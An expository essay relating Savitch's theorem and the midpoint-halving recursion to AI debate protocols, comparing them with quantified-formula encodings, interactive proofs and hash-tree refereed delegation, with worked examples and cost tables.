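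Leaving out constant factors, and writing ATIME for alternating time, the two theorems fit together as

NSPACE(S) ⊆ ATIME(S²) ⊆ DSPACE(S²).

The first inclusion squares the resource bound, and the second leaves it unchanged. When the bounds are polynomial, the two inclusions together show that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE, which is the same result as for debates.

The 1981 proof also covers the case where S is hard to compute in advance. The alternating machine guesses S with existential choices and then runs the procedure for that guess. In a debate, Alice would state S as part of her opening claim. Overstating S would lengthen the debate without helping her, because allowing for more memory doesn't make an unreachable accepting configuration reachable.

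Savitch's bound also extends to machines that switch a limited number of times between existential and universal choices. Chandra and colleagues include a theorem of Allan Borodin's about such machines with S bits of memory and at most A blocks of choices on any branch. A deterministic machine can simulate them with about A × S + S² bits. A nondeterministic machine has A = 1, but the bound stays on the order of S² for any A up to S.

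### Whether the square is still the best known bound

Savitch's theorem still seems to give the best known bound for simulating nondeterministic space deterministically. Computational Complexity (2005) pointed out that 35 years had brought no improvement, and Koucký and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the theorem "remains the best known simulation for non-determinism to date". No better bound appears to have followed by December 2026, although that autumn brought many new results in the field. In one of them, OpenAI's models proved that randomness adds no power to machines with logarithmic memory, where the general bound for randomised machines had previously been about S^(3/2). The proof has since been formalised in the proof-checking language Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 prominent problem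 families of the 372 in OpenAI's October release, and none of the 38 concerns nondeterministic space. Because the survey covers so few of the families, this is only weak evidence that the release contains no better bound.

Savitch's recursion uses on the order of (log n)² bits of memory because it stores a midpoint of log n bits at each of log n levels. For undirected graphs, in which every connection works both ways, Omer Reingold found a weaker form of the same doubling that needs only constant extra memory per level, and so logarithmic memory in total. The steps of a machine generally go one way, so his method does not apply to them.

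Koucký and colleagues eliminated the overhead in a different setting. They let a machine with logarithmic memory use a much larger memory that is already full of other data, provided it restores every bit at the end. Such a machine can solve the same problems with or without nondeterminism.

Another way to improve on Savitch would be to keep his memory bound but run in polynomial time. *Realizable Paths and the NL vs L Problem* (2010) lists this as a long-standing open problem, alongside lowering the memory. *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* cites a polynomial-time method by Barnes, Buss, Ruzzo and Schieber that needs n/2^Θ(√log n) memory, only slightly less than n. An appendix to *SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL* (2026) achieves both bounds at once, but only for a class of graphs with a limited number of walks between points.

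For time, nothing comparable to Savitch's theorem is known. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how slow any algorithm for NP-complete problems must be, is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports a consequence for nondeterministic machines in general: a deterministic machine can simulate T nondeterministic steps in

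2^O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T))

steps. That is an advance on 2^O(T), but it is still close to exponential. A bound polynomial in T would prove that P equals NP.

By the second theorem of Chandra and colleagues, a debate of length t, counting the judge's work, yields a deterministic procedure with memory proportional to t. A protocol that settled every dispute about nondeterministic machines with S bits of memory in substantially less than S² steps would therefore improve on Savitch's theorem. This suggests that such a protocol would be hard to find, but does not rule one out. The same difficulty does not arise for deterministic machines, because simply running the machine is a deterministic procedure that uses only S bits of memory.

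## Comparison with the quantified-formula encoding

Irving and colleagues prove in two sentences, without mentioning a midpoint, that debates reach all of PSPACE. The proof relies entirely on a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook, which states that deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem is in PSPACE and that a polynomial-time procedure can translate every other problem in PSPACE into it. What the debaters would argue about depends on how that translation works.

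### Playing a formula

The variables of a quantified Boolean formula are either true (1) or false (0). The quantifiers come first, followed by an ordinary formula built with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Bun (2023), in *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness*, uses these two examples:

- ∃x ∀y ∃z: (x ∨ y) ∧ z
- ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂: (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ (x₂ ∧ y₂)

The debaters set the variables from left to right. Alice sets those bound by "there exists" and wants the formula to come out true, while Bob sets those bound by "for all" and wants it to come out false. The quantified formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win. Alice wins the game on (x ∨ y) ∧ z by setting x and z to 1, whatever value Bob gives y. Bob wins the other game by setting both his variables to 0.

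The order of the quantifiers matters because a player who moves later can respond to earlier moves. The formula ∀x ∃y: x ≠ y is true, since Alice sees x and picks the opposite value. If she chooses first, the formula becomes ∃y ∀x: x ≠ y, which is false.

Once every variable has a value, the judge only has to evaluate the part after the quantifiers, which takes roughly as long as reading it. A polynomial-time judge can therefore referee any formula of polynomial length. The hard part of the translation is keeping the formula that short when the computation it encodes takes exponentially many steps.

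### Writing a computation as a formula

In the formula, a block of S variables represents a configuration of S bits. A letter such as m stands for a whole block, so ∃m stands for S quantifiers in a row.

The encoding is built from a formula step(a, b) that is true when the machine gets from a to b in one step. This formula can be short because a machine changes its memory only near the head. Bläser and Czerner (2026) point out in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* that the next value at each tape position depends only on that position and its two neighbours. This assumes that each position also records whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state. So step(a, b) is an "and" of small conditions, one for each position, and its length is proportional to S.

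The obvious way to describe a run of T steps is to give each configuration its own block of variables and connect neighbouring blocks with step. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin used essentially this method in the early 1970s to show that satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment makes a formula true, is NP-complete. It works for NP because the machines stop after polynomially many steps, but if T is exponential, the formula is as long as a transcript of the run.

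Halving looks as though it should help. Let reachᵢ(a, b) be the claim that the machine gets from a to b in 2^i steps, which is the question that Savitch's procedure REACH answers. Then

reachᵢ(a, b) = ∃m: reachᵢ₋₁(a, m) ∧ reachᵢ₋₁(m, b).

This formula is correct, but it contains two copies of the formula one level down, each of which contains two copies of the next, and so on. For a run of 2^40 steps, the result contains 2^40 copies of step, one for each step, so it is the transcript formula with its parts in a different order.

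Sipser gives a reason to expect this failure in his MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the theorem. The formula contains no "for all", so it is a satisfiability problem. In debate terms, Alice writes out the entire run, the judge checks all of it, and Bob has nothing to do. If such a formula could be short, every problem in PSPACE would be in NP.

### One copy for both halves

The standard repair gives Bob a move. Instead of joining the two halves with "and", the formula states that for both pairs (u, v) among (a, m) and (m, b), the machine gets from u to v in half the time:

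reachᵢ(a, b) = ∃m ∀(u, v) ∈ {(a, m), (m, b)}: reachᵢ₋₁(u, v).

A "for all" over two cases means the same as an "and" of them, but it needs only one copy of the subformula. The formula uses that copy for both halves, just as REACH reuses its memory for the second half.

Quantifiers in a Boolean formula range over all values, so the restriction to two pairs has to become a condition:

reachᵢ(a, b) = ∃m ∀u ∀v: [(u = a ∧ v = m) ∨ (u = m ∧ v = b)] → reachᵢ₋₁(u, v).

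The arrow means "if … then". Rao (2012), in *PSPACE*, writes it out with "or" and "not": either (u, v) is not one of the two halves, or the machine gets from u to v in the time allowed. So if Bob names any other pair, the whole expression is true and he loses at once.

Larry Stockmeyer, then a graduate student at MIT, and his adviser Albert Meyer published the theorem in 1973. In *Beyond NP* (2005), a retrospective on Stockmeyer's work, Fortnow notes that their proof uses techniques from Savitch's theorem. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the people involved called the repair the "abbreviation trick".

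Each level now adds three blocks of S variables (m, u and v) and four S-bit comparisons to the formula, instead of doubling its length. There are log₂ T levels, so the length is proportional to S log₂ T, or to S² when T = 2^S. Bun gives the same bound, counting each variable as a single symbol. But in a formula with about 3S² variables, each variable needs a distinct name of about 2 log₂ S bits, so the formula's full written length is on the order of S² log S.

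For a run of 2^40 steps with 1,000-bit configurations, the repaired formula has 120,000 variables, 160,000 single-bit comparisons and one copy of step. Without the repair, it has about 1.1 trillion copies of step.

### The formula for eight steps

The machine that replaces x with 3x + 1 mod 17 gives a formula small enough to write down. It starts from 1, and Alice falsely claims that it reaches 9 after eight steps. Her claim becomes

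∃m₁ ∀(u₁, v₁) ∈ {(1, m₁), (m₁, 9)}
∃m₂ ∀(u₂, v₂) ∈ {(u₁, m₂), (m₂, v₁)}
∃m₃ ∀(u₃, v₃) ∈ {(u₂, m₃), (m₃, v₂)}:
v₃ = 3u₃ + 1 mod 17.

Each line with quantifiers is one round of the midpoint game, and the last line is the judge's check. In the game where Alice named true midpoints for as long as she could, the variables take these values:

| Round | Alice sets | Bob sets | Claim that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
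| 1 | m₁ = 2 | (u₁, v₁) = (2, 9) | 2 to 9 in four steps |
| 2 | m₂ = 5 | (u₂, v₂) = (5, 9) | 5 to 9 in two steps |
| 3 | m₃ = 16 | (u₃, v₃) = (16, 9) | 16 to 9 in one step |

The last line is false for 16 and 9, so Bob wins. He can win whatever Alice chooses, so the formula is false. If the 9 in the first line were a 15, the formula would be true, and Alice could win by taking every midpoint from the true run.

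A number from 0 to 16 takes five bits, so Alice sets 15 Boolean variables and Bob sets 30 in the quantified-formula encoding. In the midpoint game, Bob sends only three bits.

### How the two proofs depend on each other

The eight-step formula, like the formula for any other number of steps, is the midpoint game in different notation, so the textbook proof already contains the midpoint recursion. In the lecture slides *PSPACE-completeness*, Thorstensen justifies the construction in one line: "We invoke Savitch for the recursion, and Cook-Levin for the coding." Here "the coding" refers to the formula step, and "the recursion" refers to the halving above it.

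Bun makes the connection explicit by presenting the midpoint game first and then turning it into a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave out the formula in their 2026 paper. They cite the 2018 paper for the theorem, but sketch a proof in a footnote using a halving argument that they describe as Savitch-like.

The two proofs do not confirm the theorem independently, because both rely on the claim that a false interval always has a false half. A mistake in that claim seems very unlikely, given how short the argument is, but if there were one, both proofs would fail. The quantified-formula proof should therefore not reassure a reader who doubts the midpoint proof.

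Irving and colleagues probably had halving in mind from the start. Shortly before their theorem, they write that one can rearrange a long sequential argument by stating the conclusion of its first half and then choosing which half to discuss, and that complexity theory makes this precise. The halving isn't visible in their formal proof because it happens inside a theorem the proof cites.

The formula construction also gives another proof that PSPACE = NPSPACE, which is part of Savitch's theorem. The construction works for nondeterministic machines too, as noted in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, because ∃m does not require the midpoint to be unique, and a deterministic machine can evaluate the resulting formula in polynomial memory.

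The formula adds a way to write the whole game as one short string. Complexity theorists need this to prove completeness, because a translation has to produce an input to another problem. A debate needs only rules and a polynomial-time judge, not a string encoding the game. Fortnow described such a game in 2005, thirteen years before the debate paper, and derived the PSPACE result for it directly from alternating machines.

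### What changes for the debaters and the judge

The midpoint game and the game defined by the textbook formula use the same recursion, but their players have to do different things. The table compares the two.

| | Midpoint game | Textbook formula |
|---|---|---|
| What the debaters discuss | Configurations and halves of a run | Values of Boolean variables |
| Alice's message in each round | S bits | S bits |
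| Bob's message in each round | 1 bit | 2S bits |
| Total for 2^40 steps and 1,000-bit configurations | 40,040 bits | 120,000 bits |
| Judge's last task | Run the machine for one step | Check Bob's pairs in every round, then one step |
| Honest strategy | Read off the true run | The same, if the debaters know which computation the formula encodes |

Bob's longer message contains no more information than his single bit, because he still has only two sensible choices. But he has to copy out both endpoints of the half he wants, and he loses the game if he gets even one bit wrong.

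A formula can avoid the copying if Bob sets a single variable c in each round, with 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. The expression (¬c ∧ a) ∨ (c ∧ m) can then replace each bit of u, since it equals the matching bit of a when c is 0 and of m when c is 1. A similar expression picks the bits of v from m and b. Each round lengthens these expressions by a fixed amount, so the formula's length is still proportional to S log₂ T. In the example, it now has 40,040 variables, the same as the number of bits in the midpoint game. Textbooks probably prefer pairs because they make the recursion easier to write and check.

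The textbook formula requires more work from the judge, who has to check the last interval and also confirm in every round that Bob's pair was one of the two halves. This confirmation takes up to 160,000 bit comparisons in the example.

The judge's task becomes longer but more uniform if the formula is in conjunctive normal form, an "and" of many short clauses. Stockmeyer and Meyer's theorem holds even when each clause involves only three variables. Converting a formula to this form requires extra variables for intermediate results. Bläser and Czerner introduce these with "there exists" at the end of the list of quantifiers, which gives Alice one more turn. She uses it to supply the intermediate results, and the judge then checks the clauses one at a time.

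### Finding the winning moves

The last row of the table matters most to anyone who wants to train debaters. In the midpoint game, the honest debater can always work out the next move by running the machine. The same strategy works for a formula produced by the construction above, because the formula's variables are the bits of configurations.

The 2018 proof shows only that a suitable judge exists, and the truth of a formula guarantees only that Alice has a winning strategy, not that she can find it. If the debaters have only the formula, and no information about the computation it encodes, they may have to search through the possible games, and no known method avoids exponential time in general.

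Hardware engineers have met a practical version of this problem. In bounded model checking, they ask whether a design can reach a bad state within k steps, and they hand the question to a solver as a formula. Katz, Hanna and Dershowitz (2007), in *Space-Efficient Bounded Model Checking*, compared three ways to write it, each of which corresponds to a different debate:

| Formula | Copies of step | Corresponding debate |
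|---|---|---|
| Every configuration listed, every step written out | k | Alice gives the whole run and the judge checks all of it |
| Every configuration listed, "for all" neighbouring pairs | 1 | Alice gives the whole run and Bob points to one step |
| Repeated halving | 1 | The midpoint game |

Only repeated halving avoids listing every configuration in the run. With a "for all" over neighbouring pairs, the formula needs only one copy of step, but it still needs a block of variables for each configuration.

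On 13 test cases from Intel, general-purpose solvers for quantified formulas solved almost none of the formulas with a single copy of step. Ordinary satisfiability solvers solved many of the much longer formulas with k copies, most of them within seconds. Solvers have changed since 2007, so these results are weak evidence of what is feasible today. But the gap has a more general cause, which is that a solver given the shorter formula must find good moves for both players, and the formula's length does not measure how hard that is.

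Katz and colleagues then wrote a solver for the formula with neighbouring pairs. Because the variables described a path, the solver could search forward from the initial state one configuration at a time. It solved 143 of 234 instances within five minutes each, whereas the general-purpose solvers solved three. An ordinary satisfiability solver solved 184 of the corresponding long formulas. Knowing that a formula came from a computation made a large difference, and an honest debater has the same advantage in the midpoint game.

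### When to start from a formula and when to halve

Bläser and Czerner list Hex and Othello among the many games for which deciding who wins from a given position on a board of arbitrary size is PSPACE-complete. The statement "Black can win from here" is already a quantified formula: "there is a move for Black such that for every reply by White there is a move for Black …". Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can settle such a question about Go by playing the game. The judge checks that the moves are legal and counts the score.

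Halving is a poor way to settle the same dispute. Take a game that lasts 100 moves, with 256 options at each move. Playing it takes 100 turns of eight bits each, or 800 bits. To use midpoints, the debaters would first need a machine that works out the winner, for example by examining every line of play. There are 2^800 lines, so halving the search down to a single step would take at least 800 rounds. In each round Alice would have to name a configuration of the search, which includes the line being examined and so takes at least 800 bits, for a total of at least 640,000 bits. The midpoints would also mean nothing to someone who knows the game, because knowing which line the machine was examining halfway through the search gives no reason to think that Black is winning.

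Playing the game works as a debate only if games are short. Without a limit on the number of turns, a game of Go can last exponentially many moves, and under Japanese rules the problem is complete for exponential time. Debates of polynomial length can't decide it unless PSPACE contains every problem solvable in exponential time. Chinese rules forbid any position from occurring twice, so the players must account for every earlier position. Bläser and Czerner proved in 2026 that Go under these rules is complete for exponential space, a still larger class, if a small circuit describes which positions have already occurred. Their proof starts from the same halving formula, with exponentially long configurations. The formula is then too long to write down, but a short circuit can compute which variables appear in any given clause. A midpoint game can't be used this way, because a hardness proof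 must start from an object that can be turned into a board position.

Other questions are about a specific computation, such as what a program outputs or where a simulated planet will be in a thousand years. Bisection is more natural for these. The configurations already have a meaning, the honest debater gets the midpoints by running the program, and the judge can check a step by following the program's rules. Translating the question into a formula first would produce the same midpoints, but as blocks of variables inside a list of conditions that is hard to read.

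A question can also contain both kinds of structure. *Implicit State and Goals in QBF Encodings for Positional Games (extended version)* (2023) encodes board games as quantified formulas for solvers. The outer quantifiers represent the play, with one block for each move. Checking who has won can require finding a path across the board, and two of the encodings describe that path by repeated halving. This makes the description's length logarithmic instead of linear, but adds alternations between "there exists" and "for all". The authors implemented these two encodings mainly for their theoretical interest, because they would help only in games longer than the solvers could handle. Debaters could similarly play the game to the end, and use midpoints only if they disagreed about a long computation needed to score the final position.

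## How much computing the honest debater must do

In the debate over how many primes lie below 2^200, the judge does 200 subtractions and one primality test. But Alice has to know the total to state it honestly, and the best known counting methods take about 2^100 steps, or about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. So nobody could play the honest side in this dispute, even though the proof that the honest side wins still holds.

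The midpoint game has the same limitation when T is very large. For 1,000-bit configurations and a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the costs are:

| Steps in the run | Bits in the debate | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 2^30 | 30,030 | 1 second |
| 2^40 | 40,040 | 18 minutes |
| 2^60 | 60,060 | 37 years |
| 2^80 | 80,080 | 38 million years |

For the hardest problems in PSPACE, T grows exponentially with the length of the input. The judge's work stays polynomial, but the honest debater needs configurations from exponentially many steps into the run.

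### Why a cleverer debate would not remove the cost

For some machines, a debater can compute a later state without running every step before it. For example, the machine that replaces x with 3x + 1 mod 17 takes x to 3^t x + (3^t − 1)/2 mod 17 in t steps. Alice can compute 3^t by repeated squaring, so she could find the state at the midpoint of a run of 2^1000 steps with about a thousand squarings. But the judge could use the same formula, so the judge would not need her.

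This is true more generally. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) gives the argument for single-prover proofs, and it carries over to debates. One computer can play both sides, using the honest strategy for each. Whichever side is right wins, so the verdict is the correct answer. The simulation takes Alice's time plus Bob's plus the judge's. If both honest strategies took polynomial time, the problem would be in P. Debates with polynomial-time honest debaters for every problem in PSPACE would therefore make P equal to PSPACE, which complexity theorists think very unlikely.

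A debate can make an answer much easier to check, but the honest debaters and the judge together still do at least as much computing as the fastest way of finding it requires.

### The bounds when the debaters can run the machine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore turned to computations that the debaters can afford to run. Their 2023 definition gives the honest debater a time limit but lets the opponent compute for as long as it likes. They call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater's limit is polynomial in the length of the input and the judge needs far less time than that. For a machine that takes T steps and S bits of memory, they prove these bounds for the midpoint game:

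- An honest debater runs in time O(T log T).
- The judge runs in time O(S log T).
- The judge makes O(1) queries to an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step.

The O means "up to a constant factor", so O(1) is a fixed number that does not grow with T.

Alice's part is simple. She runs the machine once, for T steps, and takes every midpoint from that run. In the paper's proof, Bob runs the machine over both halves of the disputed interval in each round. The intervals keep shrinking, so his total is

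(T/2 + T/2) + (T/4 + T/4) + … + (1 + 1) = 2T − 2 steps.

He can halve this work by checking only the first half each time. If the machine does not reach Alice's midpoint, he names the first half. Otherwise, the second half must be false, so he names that. This takes T − 1 steps in total, or seven in a dispute about eight steps.

The number of rounds does not appear in either total. The debaters' bound includes a factor of log T because the position of the machine's head can take up to log T bits to write down, so simulating one step can take time proportional to log T. On an ordinary processor, which handles a 40-bit address in one operation, this factor nearly disappears.

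The judge's bound depends on the number of rounds because the judge reads log₂ T configurations of S bits each. The judge then runs one step, which can include at most one oracle query.

How much the honest debater must compute does not depend on the opponent's computing power. An honest Alice takes her midpoints from the true run whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob's reruns are the same length whichever midpoints Alice names. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their definition as formalizing the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

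The theorem also holds when T is exponential, but then the honest debater's computing limit is exponential too. The paper leaves open whether another kind of debate could give the honest debater an efficient strategy when the full reasoning is too long for people to check.

### Storing configurations or computing them again

The theorem limits the honest debater's time but not her memory. Alice has to run the machine to the end before the debate to find out what to claim. Later she needs the middle configuration of whichever interval is in dispute. She could store a full transcript of every configuration.

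The honest debater could also store no intermediate configurations. In each round she would start from the left endpoint of the disputed interval and run the machine to the midpoint. That takes T/2 steps in the first round, T/4 in the next, and T − 1 in total, so storing nothing at most doubles her work.

Between these extremes, she can save evenly spaced checkpoints during her original run. Suppose she divides the run into c equal pieces, where c is a power of two, and stores the c − 1 configurations where the pieces meet. These include every midpoint she could need in the first log₂ c rounds. By then the disputed interval is a single piece of T/c steps, and she computes the remaining midpoints by rerunning parts of it:

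T/(2c) + T/(4c) + … + 1 = T/c − 1 steps.

Doubling the number of pieces roughly doubles the storage and halves the rerun. For 2^40 steps and 1,000-bit configurations, the options include:

| Checkpoints stored | Storage | Steps to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.1 trillion |
| 1,023 | 128 kilobytes | 1.07 billion |
| 1.05 million | 131 megabytes | 1.05 million |
| 1.07 billion | 134 gigabytes | 1,023 |
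| 1.1 trillion | 137 terabytes | 0 |

With 128 kilobytes of checkpoints, the reruns take about a second, compared with 18 minutes for the original run. More storage would save very little time. If Alice doesn't know T in advance, she can start with closely spaced checkpoints and, whenever her storage is full, discard every other one and double the spacing.

Bob can use the same checkpoints if he compares each of Alice's midpoints with the true run. The checkpoints help less with the strategy in the paper's proof, because in that strategy he also runs the machine from her midpoints, which may be false.

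In that proof, Alice keeps a more compact record of just the one bit that the machine writes in each step, which takes 137 gigabytes for 2^40 steps. But she has to replay the writes to reconstruct a configuration, so the record saves little work over rerunning the machine unless some steps take a lot of work to repeat.

### How a single prover manages without an opponent

An interactive proof has a single prover, and its judge has to toss coins. Kalai explains in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (2018) that if the judge tossed no coins, the prover could predict every question and send the whole exchange as one document. Such proofs would reach only NP. With coins, interactive proofs reach all of PSPACE, as Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir proved in two papers published in 1992. Debates reach the same class.

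In the prime-counting debate, Alice splits a total into two parts and Bob says which part is false. The sum-check protocol, which Goldreich describes, also splits a total, but it uses algebra so that nobody has to say where the error is.

Alice claims that the polynomial P(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy, with all arithmetic done mod 101, sums to 10 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The true sum is 9, with 2 coming from the half with x = 0 and 7 from the half with x = 1. To reach 10, she has to misstate the sum of at least one half, so suppose she says 2 and 8. A judge who picked a half by tossing a coin would miss the error half the time.

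Instead, the judge draws a line through Alice's two numbers, which gives 6x + 2. The true sums lie on the line 5x + 2 for every x from 0 to 100. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so if the judge picks x at random, Alice's line is wrong there with probability at least 100/101. At x = 10, for example, her line gives 62, but the true value is 52. She now has to defend 62 as the value of P(10, 0) + P(10, 1). Alice and the judge deal with y in the same way, and then the judge evaluates P at a single point. Her chance of escaping detection is at most 2/101, and a larger modulus makes it smaller.

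To apply this to a computation, the prover and judge have to express its steps as polynomials, which requires an exact mathematical description of every step. The midpoint game needs only a judge who can carry out one step.

The original method also requires a great deal of computing from the prover. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the prover's running time as 2^Ω(S log S), where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". With 40-bit configurations, a run that halts has fewer than 2^40 steps, but this prover would need about 2^213 steps, ignoring the constant.

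### The best single-prover bounds

Later methods keep the honest prover's time polynomial in T. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum introduced the best one known in *Constant-round interactive proofs for delegating computation* (2023). Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound its judge's time by S² times a power of log T, which looks too low. Goldreich's survey, which they also cite, gives S² times n^δ, where n is the input length and δ is any positive constant, leaving out logarithmic factors and the time to read the input. A smaller δ requires many more rounds. Goldreich's version covers only polynomial-time computations with memory below √n.

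Two results have since extended the range of running times. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) made the first improvement in nearly ten years, and Chen, Hong and colleagues extended the range again in June 2026. The table shows how long a polynomial-memory machine can run while keeping the judge's time polynomial and the honest prover's time polynomial in T.

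| Method | Longest run |
|---|---|
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum | n^((log n)^δ), for a small constant δ |
| Berger and colleagues | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) |
| Chen and colleagues | n^O(log n) |
| Midpoint game | any run that halts |

For longer runs, the judge's time in the June 2026 method is polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). If T is 2^10,000, then 2^√(log T) is 2^100, while the corresponding factor in the midpoint game, log T, is 10,000. No single-prover method appears to have matched the midpoint game's S log T by December 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release, and none of their titles mentions proofs of this kind.

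The June method starts much like the midpoint game. The prover divides the run into equal intervals and states the configurations between them. A lying prover can make just one interval false, and a judge who checked a few at random would probably miss it. The prover must therefore also send checksums of the intermediate configurations. These checksums and some further tests make a single false interval conflict with the true configurations in many places, so a random sample is likely to find a conflict. Most of the protocol's complexity comes from finding an error that Bob could locate with one bit per round.

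### What the second debater has to contribute

With a second debater, the judge needs no randomness or algebra, and the honest debater does little more than run the machine once. But the judge has to rely on one of the two debaters being honest and able to do the computation.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two AI models with proper incentives and equal computational abilities, one of which is truthful. The midpoint game's theorem allows an opponent with unlimited time, so the debaters don't need equal abilities, but the honest debater must be able to run the machine for about T steps.

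The effect of having too little computing power depends on the debater's role. Suppose the run has 2^40 steps, Alice is lying, and Bob can compute only 2^30 steps. He cannot check her midpoints until the disputed interval is down to 2^30 steps, so he has to guess for ten rounds. If Alice makes only one half false each time and Bob chooses between the halves by coin toss, he reaches a false interval with probability 1/1,024. An honest Alice with the same limit is worse off, because she needs the exact configuration after 2^39 steps for her first midpoint and cannot compute it.

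Bob's honesty matters just as much, because if he deliberately names true halves, Alice wins with a false answer and the judge cannot tell. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models is trustworthy.

One proposal uses a single prover whose state the judge can save and restore. The judge asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so the prover cannot adapt one answer to the other questions. In an experiment with an image classifier as the oracle, the judge made a median of about 76 queries, while evaluating the largest circuit directly would have taken 2^26, or about 67 million. The judge was faster than direct evaluation only for circuits with more than about seven million queries. That comparison leaves out a one-time preparation that takes time roughly proportional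 to the circuit's size, so the method saves time overall only if the judge reuses the circuit on many inputs.

The method also requires the output to stay the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Without that condition, a single wrong answer could change the output, and a judge with one prover might have to check every answer, whereas the judge in the midpoint game checks at most one.

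## Judging when a configuration is too large to read

The judge in the midpoint game needs time proportional to S log T, which is practical only if S is small, and many programs use gigabytes of memory. For a machine with 2^33 bytes of memory (about 8.6 gigabytes) and a run of 2^40 steps, Alice's forty midpoints total about 344 gigabytes. A judge who reads only the two configurations at the ends of the last interval still has to read 17 gigabytes, even though the two are almost identical because one step changes only a few bytes.

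The debaters can spare the judge this reading by sending a short fingerprint of each configuration and showing only the relevant bytes. Alternatively, Alice can write out the whole run, and the judge can read only the place Bob points to.

### Hash trees

A hash function turns a string of any length into a short one, typically 256 bits long, called its hash. The function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same hash, even though such pairs exist because there are more long strings than short ones. With a collision-resistant function, a debater who sends the hash of a configuration is committed to that configuration, because they cannot feasibly produce a different one with the same hash later.

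A single hash of the whole memory would not help the judge much, because checking one byte against it would take all 8.6 gigabytes. A hash tree (also called a Merkle tree) gets around this. The debater cuts the memory into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left, called the root. For four blocks w, x, y and z,

root = H( H(H(w), H(x)), H(H(y), H(z)) ).

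To prove that the third block is y, the debater sends y, H(z) and H(H(w), H(x)). The judge hashes y, combines the result with H(z), combines that with H(H(w), H(x)), and compares the outcome with the root. If a debater passed this test with a different block, two different strings would have the same hash at some step, so the debater would have found a collision.

With 32-byte blocks, the machine above has 2^28 blocks. The proof for one block consists of the block and 28 hashes, which total 928 bytes. The machine's internal state can go in a block of its own.

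### Refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum combined hash trees with halving in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and published a journal version as *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with little computing power sends a computation to several servers and wants to get the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The client corresponds to the judge, and two servers that return different answers correspond to Alice and Bob.

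Unlike in the midpoint game, both sides state midpoints. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014), in *VerSum*, describe the search, which goes like this:

1. Each debater sends the root of the configuration after T/2 steps.
2. If the roots match, the judge asks for the roots after 3T/4 steps. If they differ, the judge asks for the roots after T/4 steps. The judge keeps halving until the roots match after m steps and differ after m + 1.
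3. A debater opens the memory blocks that the machine touches in the next step. The judge checks them against the root that both debaters gave for step m, carries out the step and computes the new root. A debater whose root for step m + 1 is different loses.

The judge now chooses the half by comparing two hashes, so Bob no longer has to. An honest Bob therefore can't lose by picking the wrong half, but like Alice, he can lose by getting a midpoint wrong.

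The machine that replaces x with 3x + 1 mod 17 has configurations small enough to send without hashing. Starting from 1, Alice claims it reaches 9 after eight steps and Bob claims 15. After four steps both say 2, so the judge checks a later step. After six steps Alice says 10 and Bob says 5, so the judge checks an earlier one. After five steps Alice says 3 and Bob says 7. They agree on 2 after four steps, and 3 × 2 + 1 is 7, so Alice loses.

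When the memory is large, the judge has to work out the root of the new configuration without reading most of that configuration. The judge can do this using the hashes that prove what a block contained before the step, by replacing the old block with the new one and recomputing the hashes above it, up to the root. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes this as a version of the machine's step that works entirely on hashes, given a log of every memory access in the step. If a step touches four blocks, the proofs take about 3.7 kilobytes and the roots exchanged during the search take another 2.6, so the judge reads about 6 kilobytes instead of 17 gigabytes.

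Posting more roots per round reduces the number of rounds. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), one side posts c roots at a time and the other names the first that differs from its own, so a dispute over T steps takes log T / log c rounds. With c = 1,024, a dispute over 2^40 steps takes four rounds and about 131 kilobytes of roots.

The protocol also works with more than two servers. Whenever two of them disagree, the judge settles their dispute and ignores the loser from then on. An honest server never loses, so the correct answer survives even if most of the servers lie, which would defeat a majority vote.

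Hashing adds to the honest debater's work. A debater who keeps the tree up to date during the run recomputes 29 hashes for every block the machine writes, or about 3 × 10^13 hashes over 2^40 steps. Building a new tree for each of the forty configurations the judge asks about takes far fewer, about 2 × 10^10 hashes in total. The debater still has to recover those configurations from checkpoints, as in the ordinary midpoint game.

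### Why the search finds a wrong step

The debaters agree on the starting configuration and disagree on the final one, so at some point in the run they agree on one configuration and disagree on the next. The machine is deterministic, so the configuration they agree on has only one correct successor, and at most one debater can have given that successor's root. The honest debater takes every configuration from the correct run and so is always right.

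The judge may not find the first step at which the debaters would have disagreed. In the example above, Alice might have given a false number after step two if the judge had asked for it. Missing the first disagreement does no harm, because any match followed by a mismatch exposes her.

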